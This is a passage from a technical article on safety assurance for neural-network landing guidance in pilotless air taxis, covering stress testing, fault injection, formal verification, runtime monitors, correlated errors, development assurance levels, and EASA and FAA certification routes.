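where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so each unlikely disturbance costs points. The best score therefore belongs to the failure that needs the least unusual chain of events. A hurricane would push any air taxi off its pad, but a series of ordinary gusts that does the same is more useful to know about. Safe runs usually lose points according to how far they were from a failure, which guides the program before it has found one.

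The method of searching for failure scenarios in simulation comes from aviation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which describes the method for ships, cites early work by Lee and colleagues on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They searched for the most likely flight paths leading to a mid-air collision. The search program doesn't need access to the tested system's internals, so the method also works on neural networks.

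The main weakness of adaptive stress testing, as Delecki and colleagues point out, is that it tends to find the same failure repeatedly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and a sampling method to the planning software of commercial self-driving vehicles. The researchers extracted the common patterns behind the collisions they found, and those patterns caused collisions again in the same and similar traffic situations. The search still tends to converge on a few kinds of failure, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

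Each run takes computing time, so it also helps to pick tests that are likely to reveal failures in advance. *DreamTest* (2026) does this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It uses the controller's training log to build a fast, approximate model of the simulator, predicts which test conditions will end in failure, and runs only those in the real simulator. Its predictions are probably least reliable for conditions that never occurred in training, which are also the conditions where a learned controller most needs testing.

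### Injecting faults

Engineers already know from the FMEA how often hardware breaks, but not how the learned component will behave afterwards. To find out, they can force a fault in every simulation run, for example by freezing the camera image, adding an error to the height sensor's reading, stopping a rotor or jamming an actuator.

The learned component has to be in the loop during these tests. When a rotor stops, the aircraft tilts and the pad appears at an odd angle. The network then gets the pad's position wrong, guidance steers towards the wrong spot, and the next image shows the pad from a worse position. Recorded images can't reproduce this sequence because they don't change in response to the network's output.

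Fault injection is a form of importance sampling, so the error rate measured in simulation has to be multiplied by the probability of the injected fault. Suppose the example aircraft has eight motors, each failing at the rate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour from Justin and colleagues' study. The probability that one of them fails during a 30-second descent is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that engineers simulate 10,000 descents with a motor failure in each, and the network makes a harmful error in 100 of them. The probability of a motor failure followed by a harmful error is then 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, about 6% of the network's limit of 10⁻⁷. Random sampling would produce one such error in about 160 million landings.

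Engineers can also use the failure rates to decide which combinations to test. On an aircraft with 12 such motors, three independent failures in a 15-minute flight have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, far below any probability budget. Three rotors are much more likely to stop together because they share a cooling system or a power supply, so engineers should inject faults into those groups first. They can then use adaptive stress testing to choose when each fault occurs, because trying every combination of times would add billions of cases.

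### Learned controllers in air-taxi simulators

NASA has published a simulator, the Generic Urban Air Mobility simulation (GUAM), on which anyone can try such tests. It models the weather and an air taxi with separate propellers for lift and cruise, including the aircraft's sensors and controls. *A Systems Approach to AI Model Integration and Performance Evaluation*, by Campbell, Acheson and Gregory, describes an extension, py-guam, that runs machine-learning code inside the simulation at each time step. One of its detectors is a network trained to reproduce data from normal manoeuvres. If the network reproduces the current data badly, the aircraft may be losing control.

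The experts Campbell and colleagues interviewed recommended using GUAM to measure how accurately a learned component detects sensor and control-surface faults, and how quickly the aircraft recovers. The results section covers only these interviews and a comparison with the safety standard UL 4600, so it gives no detection rates. A planned reinforcement-learning part did not exist when the paper appeared.

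In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024), Alvarez, Brittain and Young of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA trained networks to decide what an air taxi over New York should do when its flight can't go as planned. At each step, a network could keep to the planned route or change heading by one or five degrees. It had to deal with weak or failed batteries, wind, no-fly zones and an area where poor navigation could cause a loss of control. Their evaluation covered 100 simulated days with up to 100 aircraft in the air at once.

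| Decision-maker | Aircraft that reached a vertiport |
|---|---|
| Better of two learned networks | 95.2% |
| Other learned network | 91.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 76.1% |
| No intervention | 46.2% |

Of the aircraft flown by the better network, 0.07% lost control, compared with 21.8% of those that followed the hand-written rules. However, the rules accepted routes with some risk of losing control, and stricter settings made more aircraft run out of energy.

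The remaining 4.8% isn't a failure rate for air taxis in service, because Alvarez and colleagues had placed the dangerous area across the main routes and given many aircraft too little energy for their flights. Engineers would have to weight each situation by how often it occurs in practice to turn the result into a probability per flight. The 266 million simulated flight hours used in training don't count as test hours either, because the network kept changing.

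The tests also used the same simulator as the training, so an unrealistic battery model would have distorted both in the same way. Some of the networks' flight paths looked unsuitable for real operations even though the aircraft arrived, and a test that records only arrivals would not detect this.

### Proving a property instead of sampling

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not treat testing as sufficient, because testing cannot show the absence of errors. Formal verification can, within limits, by proving mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a region, including untested ones.

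A common technique calculates the range of values each neuron can output. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The software repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final output. If the landing network's final range stays within one metre of the true pad position, the property holds for the whole region. The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones because the technique does not account for several neurons depending on the same input. If they are too wide to prove the property, the software splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

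It is feasible to prove properties of small networks with few inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks for the unmanned version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. This result is useful because it covers a set of situations that pilots and engineers can describe in words.

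For camera images, the proofs are much more limited. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with how the image of a flat scene changes when the camera moves, as the image of a pad does during a descent. To keep the proof manageable, the researchers used a small network and shrank the runway images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also had the network determine only whether there was a runway, not where it was, and left out images in which the runway was neither clearly visible nor practically absent. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on landing datasets, other researchers have proved robustness for networks that locate points on a runway to calculate the aircraft's position, which is closer to the example aircraft's task.

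Most image proofs cover small changes to one picture, such as changing each pixel by no more than a set amount. They show that the answer stays the same under those changes, but not that it would be right for a picture of another roof. A raindrop on the lens may also change a few pixels by more than the proof covers.

Dong and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer less useful than the proportion of inputs in a region that the network gets wrong, since no practical network is right about every image. They estimate this proportion for many small regions and weight each by how often its inputs occur in service. The result is a probability that can be used in a fault tree, but it is an estimate rather than a proof.

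### When a search finds nothing

If 30,000 random landings in the simulator produce no failure, the simulated failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. An adaptive search of 30,000 runs that finds no failure doesn't give such a bound, because it may have concentrated its runs in the wrong part of the range of scenarios. Engineers can get some idea of how well the search finds failures by testing it on a network with a known one. For example, they could train a second network without any images of wet roofs, confirm that it fails on them, and check whether the search finds the failure. If it doesn't, finding none in the real network is only weak evidence that none exist.

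Both results are about simulated landings. In conditions where a real landing would fail, the simulator shows either a failure or a safe landing, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulator shows a safe landing)

More simulation reduces only the uncertainty in the simulated failure rate. To estimate how often the simulator disagrees with reality, engineers have to fly real landings, repeat each one in the simulator and compare the outcomes. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 flights without a disagreement show that the disagreement rate is below 10⁻³. Adding this to a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁷ still gives about 10⁻³, so the 30 million simulated landings have hardly improved the guarantee.

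Engineers can learn more from each flight by comparing the sizes of real and simulated position errors than by only counting failures. If the errors agree to within a few centimetres in many kinds of light and weather, engineers can reasonably trust the simulator in similar conditions. Moss and colleagues propose something similar for the runway detector, with test flights at selected points that are safe to fly. This is good engineering evidence, but nobody can derive 10⁻⁷ from it, because the simulator's builders may not have thought to include the rare scenes that matter most.

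The frequencies assumed in the simulation can also be wrong. If low sun on a wet roof occurs in one landing in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, it contributes ten times as much to the failure rate as estimated, even if the simulated images are realistic.

### What happens to a scenario once it is found

Engineers first have to find out whether a failure found in simulation would also happen in reality. They might photograph a wet roof at sunset from a helicopter and run the network on the pictures. If the network handles the real pictures well, the simulator needs correcting. Otherwise, they add the scenario to the hazard table.

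The next step is to compare the failure rate with the budget. In the earlier example, low sun on a wet roof made the network fail once in a million landings, ten times its limit. The manufacturer could exclude that combination from the ODD, provided the aircraft or its supervisor can recognise it in time, or collect more images and retrain the network.

The engineers also have to run the same scenario on the independent check. The fault tree assumes that the check misses one in a thousand of the network's errors. If the same glare makes it miss half of them, this scenario alone causes an undetected wrong position once in two million landings, which is 5,000 times the budget of 10⁻¹⁰. The glare then belongs in the fault tree as a common cause above the AND gate, and improving the network alone may not be enough.

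Further training can also undo earlier progress. When Alvarez and colleagues added a new hazard, a network lost some of what it had learned before. A retrained network therefore has to be tested again for every row of the table. It also needs new random landings for the zero-failure rule, because good results on the landings used to correct it would prove very little.

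## Designing the aircraft so that unlisted failures are caught

Designers cannot show by testing that the network makes as few as 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per landing, and some of its errors will have causes that nobody has listed. They therefore design the rest of the aircraft so that a wrong position does no harm. A run-time monitor that compares the reported position with an independent measurement works the same way whether a wet roof or a rooftop tennis court caused the error.

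### What each check catches

Designers can check the flight conditions, the image before it reaches the network, the network's internal values, or the position it outputs.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Images unlike the training images | Ordinary-looking images that the network gets wrong |
| ODD monitor | Flight outside the permitted conditions, if a sensor measures them | Errors within the permitted conditions |
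| Monitor of the network's internal values | Values unlike those that accompany correct answers | Wrong answers with ordinary internal values |
| Output limits | Impossible positions and sudden jumps | A steady offset of a few metres |
| Dissimilar sensor | Errors larger than the usual disagreement between the two sources | Errors in conditions that also upset the sensor |

Output limits are the easiest safeguard to add. Guidance can reject a pad position that is more than 20 metres from the one on the map, or that has moved further since the last image than the aircraft could have flown. But if the network keeps mistaking a roof 15 metres away for the pad, the reported position passes both checks, because it is within 20 metres of the mapped position and moves as smoothly as the correct one would.

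A margin around the output has the same limitation. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a method from road vehicles that enlarges the box a network draws around an obstacle. The method's inventors proved how much enlargement is enough for the box to contain the whole obstacle, but the proof applies only if the original box overlaps the obstacle. An air taxi could require some clear space around the reported position, which would protect against small errors but not against choosing the wrong roof.

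Input filters and ODD monitors are harder to judge without an experiment. *Can Urban Air Mobility Become Reality?* (Pak, Asmer and colleagues, 2023) summarises HorizonUAM, an air-taxi project in which the German Aerospace Center worked on an ODD monitor. Torens and colleagues at the centre later published a method that checks the aircraft's state and surroundings against the ODD, and simple properties of the camera image against the training data.

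In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built an input filter on the German model and tested it with two other monitors on a small network that finds runways in images. The filter measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these falls at the extremes of the training data. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within a permitted approach cone. The third monitor records the range of values in the network's final layer when its answers are correct, and rejects answers whose values fall outside that range.

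The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The table gives each result as a share of all the images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input filter | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
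| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. They caught errors in 9.7% of all images, only slightly more than the 8.2% that rejecting as many images at random would have caught. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance, since 38% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

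Some of this is due to the test. It used a strict criterion, counting a runway as found only if the network's box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. Many images were also from outside the approach cone, where an aircraft in service would rarely be. The ODD monitor could not check the weather because the dataset didn't record it. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good answers for a safety-critical system.

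The researchers also damaged the images on purpose. With strong random noise, the input filter rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the network still got right. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network got 38.6% of images wrong, and the filter caught fewer than a sixth of those errors. The blur is more worrying for an air taxi because it is closer to what rain or frost does to a lens.

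### What the monitor calculation depends on

The remaining check is a second measurement of the pad position by a different kind of sensor. For the example aircraft, suppose the network reports a harmful wrong position in one landing out of 10,000, and the monitor misses one wrong position in a million. If the two are independent, the probability of an undetected wrong position is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ per landing

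which just meets the budget.

Now suppose that 1% of the network's wrong positions occur in conditions that also blind the monitor. In those landings the monitor contributes nothing, so the probability is at least 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, ten thousand times too high. In general, if *p* is the network's error rate, *m* the monitor's ordinary miss rate and *c* the share of network errors in which the monitor is blind, then

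P(undetected) = *p* · [*c* + (1 − *c*) · *m*]

| Share of errors in which the monitor is blind (*c*) | Undetected wrong positions per landing | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |

Once *c* is much larger than *m*, lowering the monitor's ordinary miss rate has almost no effect. In the last row, reducing *m* from one in a million to one in a billion would leave the result at 10⁻⁶.

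The design is less fragile if it relies more on the network's own accuracy. If the network is wrong once in ten million landings and the monitor misses one error in a thousand, the product is also 10⁻¹⁰. But if 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, the rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is 11 times the budget, compared with 10,000 times for the other design. The two designs look equally safe in a fault tree with an ordinary AND gate.

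Testing cannot establish a very small *c* either. To show at 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in a million of the network's errors, testers would need three million landings in which the network is wrong. At one error per 10,000 landings, that takes 30 billion landings, as many as it would take to show the same failure rate for a network with no monitor. Testers could save time by forcing wrong positions in simulation, but an error forced in good light doesn't reproduce the glare that would have caused a real one.

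The case for a small *c* therefore has to come mainly from physics. A satellite navigation receiver doesn't depend on light, so low sun cannot affect it, although tall buildings can block or reflect its signals. A laser scanner supplies its own light, but a wet roof can reflect the beam away from it, and wet roofs are already on the list of possible causes of camera errors. In a common mode analysis, engineers would check whether each known cause of network errors also affects the second sensor. This analysis covers an unlisted cause only if that cause acts through light or appearance, as the listed ones do.

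### Several networks instead of one

Checking a network against one or two others depends on the networks failing separately, as does the voting among flight-control computers that aircraft already use. Doubts that software fails this way go back to an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

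Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence task. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Different programmers had evidently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

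The experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless. It shows that engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates.

There is reason to expect the same of networks, because those that learn the same task from similar images are likely to fail on the same images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that different networks were remarkably consistent in which images they misclassified, whatever their architecture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More encouragingly, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, 2022) reported that errors became less correlated as training methods and data became more different.

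These experiments make it unreasonable to assume by default that *c* is zero, but they don't give its value for an air taxi because none of them measured landing networks. A manufacturer that wants credit for a second network should train it on different images from a different kind of sensor, then count how often both networks are wrong in the same landing.

A simple vote among three networks wouldn't be enough even if their errors were completely independent. If each network is wrong in one landing out of 10,000, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same landing is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 300 times the budget. Two wrong networks must also choose the same wrong place to win the vote, which lowers the figure, but they will do so if both mistake the same roof for the pad.

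The runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues assessed uses this kind of redundancy, with three cameras each feeding its own network. They added it because a network cannot detect when its answer to a normal image is wrong. The flight management system announces a failure when the answers from all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This rule works if the lanes give three different answers and go on doing so. It produces no announcement in the following cases:

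- All three lanes agree on the same wrong answer.
- Two lanes agree on a wrong answer and the third is right.
- The lanes disagree for nine cycles, two of them agree for one cycle, and the count starts again.

If a raindrop on one lens affects one lane, the other two outvote it, but darkness affects all three. The network did much worse at night, so if all three lanes run the same network, their agreement is weakest as evidence when the aircraft most needs it. The rule also doesn't define how far apart two answers must be to disagree, or what the aircraft should do after the announcement if nobody is on board to act on it, although on a runway it can at least brake.

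Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration of the concept and list run-time detection of network failures among the open questions. A stronger rule would check the agreed answer against something other than a camera.

### Storing the known errors

Christensen and colleagues combined collision-avoidance networks with a store of corrections, and they call the combination a safety net. It has no unknown errors on the inputs in their table. Its main strength is that safety doesn't depend on how good the network is, because a worse network only needs a bigger store of corrections. They argue that the safety net satisfies EASA's objective for bounds on the generalisation error better than any statistical estimate could, because the error over the whole table is exactly zero.

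Each answer took 20 to 57 microseconds on a powerful desktop computer. The collision-avoidance system needs only one answer per second, which leaves enough margin for slower aircraft hardware.

The guarantee doesn't extend between the table's entries. There, the original collision-avoidance system interpolates but the safety net takes the nearest entry, so their advice can differ. Damour and colleagues (2021) had earlier covered these in-between points by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. They used formal verification to find the boxes throughout which the network's advice was consistent with the table, and put the rest in the safety net. However, they held the speeds of both aircraft fixed to keep the number of boxes manageable.

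A safety net for the landing network could store only conditions in which tests have shown the network to be unreliable. It could not store images, because the camera will never take exactly the same one twice. Storing conditions amounts to excluding them from the operational design domain (ODD), and it protects only against combinations of conditions that somebody has found.

### When switching does harm

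Once a monitor rejects the pad position, something else has to guide the aircraft. Engineers usually provide for this with run-time assurance, which surrounds a complex function with a simpler monitor, switch and backup controller. They develop these three parts more rigorously than the complex function. The standards body ASTM International covers such designs in its practice F3269.

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that this works in aviation compelling, and cite a system that automatically keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. When the predicted flight path meets the terrain, the system takes over, levels the wings and pulls up. Its backup manoeuvre is simple and nearly always right, because the air above a diving aircraft is usually empty.

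A landing air taxi has no equivalent. Climbing away needs power that a failed motor may have removed, hovering drains the battery, and continuing down needs the position that the monitor has just rejected. Which option is best depends on the height. Suppose the aircraft is descending at two metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to confirm an error, and the aircraft can slow its descent by one metre per second every second. It drops one metre during the confirmation and another two while it stops:

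2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres

Below three metres, an order to climb comes too late to prevent contact, so the aircraft would touch the pad while its motors were running up and might bounce or tip. Continuing straight down from the last position that passed the checks is probably better. The switch therefore needs a reliable height measurement, because a wrong one can make an otherwise harmless correction cause an accident.

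Switching guidance can also disturb the aircraft's flight. If the network has drifted by three metres and the backup starts from the right position, the target jumps sideways by that distance and the controller tilts the aircraft to follow it. This would matter little in cruise, but next to a parked aircraft the tilt could make a rotor hit it. Designers can limit how fast the target moves. They can also prevent the aircraft from returning to the network until after the next landing, so that a position near the monitor's threshold doesn't make it switch back and forth.

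Fenn and colleagues add that the switching behaviour may itself be a safety requirement, and that developers may define it with too little rigour. For instance, the people training the network might find it unreliable below ten metres in rain, so the switch should use the backup in those conditions. The switch needs the strictest development level, but its rule would rest on a finding the network's developers made at a more lenient level.

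A simple backup can still be unsafe. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared two responses to a failure on a drone over a populated area. Opening a parachute requires no software to recognise streets, but the drone can land on one. Using learned components under run-time monitoring to look for a safe landing area proved much safer.

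### Alarms when no pilot can take over

The example aircraft has no pilot to land by eye, so every alarm counts as a loss of the pad position. This is a hazardous failure condition, which is allowed in at most one landing in 40 million.

The monitor's correct alarms alone exceed this limit. If the network is wrong in one landing out of 10,000, a perfect monitor rejects the position that often, which is 4,000 times the permitted rate. At four landings per flight hour, this happens 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, a rate allowed only for a minor failure condition. The design with the less accurate network therefore meets the budget for undetected errors only by making diversions so frequent that they must be nearly harmless. If the network is wrong once in ten million landings, the correct alarms exceed the hazardous target only fourfold and would be well within the target for a major failure condition.

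False alarms come on top of that, and reducing them makes the monitor miss more. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ordinary disagreement between the network and the second sensor when both are working well, and suppose that the disagreement follows a normal distribution and that the monitor makes one comparison per landing. To raise a false alarm in no more than one landing in 40 million, the monitor's threshold has to be at least 5.6σ. To miss no more than one in a million errors of one metre, the threshold has to be at least 4.75σ below one metre. Both are possible only if

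5.6σ + 4.75σ ≤ 1 metre, so σ ≤ about 10 centimetres

Real disagreements have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true requirement would be stricter.

If a second sensor can locate the pad to within ten centimetres in nearly every landing, the network may be unnecessary. Fenn and colleagues raise the same doubt about conventional backups that can do everything the learned function does. One answer is that two moderately reliable measurements are safer together than either alone. Another is to make larger errors harmless, because a pad with three metres of extra clearance on every side would tolerate a much cruder monitor. For a manufacturer that can choose its pads, the paint and concrete for larger ones may cost less than a better sensor.

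The backup also has to cope with many alarms at once. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land 20 times a day makes 2,000 landings a day, so a network error rate of one in 10,000 landings produces one diversion every five days on average, but the diversions won't be evenly spaced. If low sun after a shower causes the errors, several aircraft with little energy left may need the city's one or two emergency vertiports within the same half hour. A second approach from another direction would resolve some of these cases, since the glare depends on the angle, but it won't help if the network errs because the operator has repainted the pad.

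### Whether a monitor lowers the DAL

An undetected wrong pad position is catastrophic, so the landing guidance starts at DAL A. There is no accepted way to develop a network to that level. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that learned components can fit conventional development processes only up to DAL C, and only for selected applications such as reading runway signs. A manufacturer therefore has a strong incentive to put the monitor at DAL A and the network at DAL C.

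Conventional practice permits this division for ordinary software. For a learned function inside a DAL A shell, Fenn and colleagues set out what it would require:

- The learned function must be developed to at least DAL C, and the design may use the reduction only once. If the aircraft-level assessment has already lowered the level of the landing guidance because another system backs it up, the designers can't lower it again inside the guidance.
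- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may disable the monitor.

Separate processors and power supplies can satisfy the last requirement. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can satisfy the other two for a learned function. For the landing network, the monitor only has to detect a few classes of unacceptable output, so the main difficulty is detecting them "under all operating conditions". A design in which 1% of the wrong positions occur when the monitor cannot detect them fails both this requirement and the budget for the same reason.

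If the monitor uses the same camera image as the network, after software has cropped and resized it, a cropping error would mislead both. Either the cropping software also has to meet DAL A, or the monitor needs the original image. Many input filters are also trained on data, so a manufacturer that relied on one as its DAL A monitor would face the same problem with the filter as with the original network.

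Adding a safety net does not reduce the required development assurance level (DAL). For any given input, either the network or the stored table supplies the answer and nothing checks it, so Fenn and colleagues treat the combination as a single channel in which every part is assigned the full DAL.

Durand and colleagues assigned DAL C to their runway detector partly because conventional software limits and monitors its output. But the only network failure in their sample hazard table is failing to detect a runway. Detecting a runway in the wrong place would appear at a higher level of the system as a wrong aircraft position, which they class as hazardous. DAL C is therefore adequate only if the conventional software catches this error.

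Moving the burden to the monitor is worthwhile only if the monitor is simple enough to develop at DAL A. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for electric multi-rotor aircraft designed by the German manufacturer Volocopter. Engineers use a formal language to specify the conditions that indicate a fault or hazard, and a tool generates the monitor from that specification. Because the aircraft's safety depends on the monitor, engineers have to develop it to strict aeronautical standards. A separate layer adapts the monitor to each environment it runs in, so the generated core stays the same.

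This suits rules such as "reject the position if it differs from the second sensor by more than 60 centimetres", which a reviewer can check against a few lines of code. Even at the lower DAL C, the manufacturer still has to show that the network is wrong in no more than one landing out of 10,000, because the calculation for the monitor depends on that limit.

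## Completing the assessment and getting it accepted

Once the example aircraft exists, its engineers have to replace the budgets in the fault tree with evidence. They do this in the system safety assessment (SSA), which supports the manufacturer's application to the aviation authority. A learned landing network needs records in the SSA that a camera or a pump doesn't, and the authorities are still working out how to judge those records.

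### What the SSA contains

The SSA has an entry for each failure condition from the hazard assessment. Engineers can close an entry when they have evidence for every basic event beneath it, have confirmed the assumptions behind its severity class, and can explain why each known problem is tolerable. The table shows what they would need to close the entry for the undetected wrong pad position. It applies to the design in which the network may make a harmful error in one landing out of ten million and the independent check misses one such error in a thousand.

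| Part of the entry | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Network's error rate | About 30 million complete test landings without a harmful error, with results for each kind of light and weather |
| Check's miss rate | Tests on landings in which the network is wrong |
| Simulator | A comparison of real and simulated position errors |
| Camera, processor and power supply | Failure rates from the FMEA, and the time between tests |
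| ODD | How often each condition occurs, and what keeps the aircraft out of excluded ones |
| Common causes | Whether anything that upsets the network also upsets the check |
| Open problems | Every known error of the network, with the reason for accepting it |
| Configuration | The exact versions of the network, training data, image-processing software, camera and processor |

The check's miss rate is especially hard to measure because the network's natural errors are too rare to test the check on. The testers therefore have to provoke errors in the simulator, and the engineers have to justify treating these as representative of natural ones.

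The ODD entry has to connect two descriptions of the operating conditions. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "ODD" for those in which the learned component works. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must trace parameters between the two, and that the component's ODD needs finer detail. For instance, if the aircraft may fly in light rain, the component's ODD should also cover drops on the camera lens.

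Nobody can yet tell directly from a dataset whether it covers the ODD well enough. The MLEAP consortium, made up of Airbus Protect and two partners, tested methods for assessing this in a research project for EASA. The *MLEAP Final Report* identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but no tested method could isolate them, and experts still had to interpret the results. An SSA that gives a "completeness score" of 98% should therefore also state what the experts examined and what they found missing.

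Open problems in a learned component need different treatment from those in conventional software, where developers might list a handful of known mistakes. A network that is wrong on 1% of 26,000 test images has 260 known errors, and retraining it to correct them may create others. Engineers can group the errors by condition and, for each group, exclude the condition from the ODD, show that the check catches the errors, or count them in the error rate. They should look hardest at the errors that fit no group, because these may have a cause that nobody has listed.

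The people who judge the network also need data that its trainers haven't seen. Paul and colleagues require separate datasets for development and qualification (the final verification for certification). If the trainers know the qualification data, they may produce a network that does well only on those data. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, also provides for verification data for use by people outside the development team, but allows these data to overlap with the team's own. For a catastrophic failure condition, the stricter separation is preferable.

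### An assessor's checks

An assessor can learn a lot by looking for signs that an argument has gone wrong:

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The severity classes are still justified | A condition has moved from catastrophic to hazardous because "the supervisor will intervene" |
| The network meets its limit in every condition | A single average hides poor results at night |
| Evidence supports each AND gate | The fault tree multiplies two average rates, and nobody has tested the check on landings in which the network was wrong |
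| The test samples are independent | The sample size is thousands of images, but they come from a few flights |
| The test data are fresh | Trainers corrected the network using failed test landings, and testers counted the same landings again as successes |
| The budget covers unknown causes | The known causes use up all of it |
| The tests apply to the installed system | The test report names an older network, or the aircraft crops images with different software |
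| The aircraft stays within the ODD | The ODD excludes glare, but no sensor or person can recognise glare in time |
| Every alarm leads to a safe landing | The SSA counts alarms as successes and leaves out the diversions they cause |
| The simulator agrees with reality | The SSA reports millions of simulated landings but no comparison with flights |

An average loss can hide poor performance in some conditions. The runway-alignment network's average loss over all 26,396 test images is about 6.4, which would comfortably meet an acceptance limit of 8, but its loss at night is 15.7. An assessor who asks for the results by lighting condition will quickly find this.

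### EASA's guidance and proposals

EASA classifies AI applications by their degree of human involvement. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The example aircraft belongs at Level 3 because its supervisor can't correct an error in the last seconds of a descent.

EASA published Issue 2 of its AI concept paper in March 2024 as guidance for Levels 1 and 2. Its main idea is learning assurance, which means finding and correcting errors in the learning process and showing that the resulting component performs well enough, including on new or disturbed inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this includes a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new data. But the MLEAP consortium warns that some measures used to derive such bounds correlate negatively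 with generalisation, so a network with a better score may do worse on new images.

The limits on what EASA will accept matter more for an air taxi. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will accept only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before installing it, and will not accept learned components at DAL A or B. A component also can't be given a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. It is therefore unclear whether EASA would accept a DAL C network inside a DAL A monitor.

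EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of comments. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives the release date as 3 June 2026 and describes it as a step towards future rules.

EASA began the rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the notice is the first part of a two-stage proposal and is meant to prepare for AI assistance and human–AI teaming. A pilotless aircraft requires more autonomy than either of these uses.

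In the meantime, EASA can agree special conditions with individual applicants. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun warnings to come first and traffic detection next. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work mentions no approved product, though EASA doesn't present the summary as complete. Any approval of these systems, which warn a pilot, would be weak precedent for approving a network that steers the landing.

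### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance (2024) is a strategy and doesn't prescribe detailed certification rules. Under its principles, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants should use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and start with functions whose failure would do little harm. Initial approvals will cover "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, but not "learning" AI, which continues to change. Responsibility stays with the designers and developers.

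The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company submitted a description of the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper. Collins had deliberately chosen an easy case, a DAL D function whose bad recommendations the pilot can ignore.

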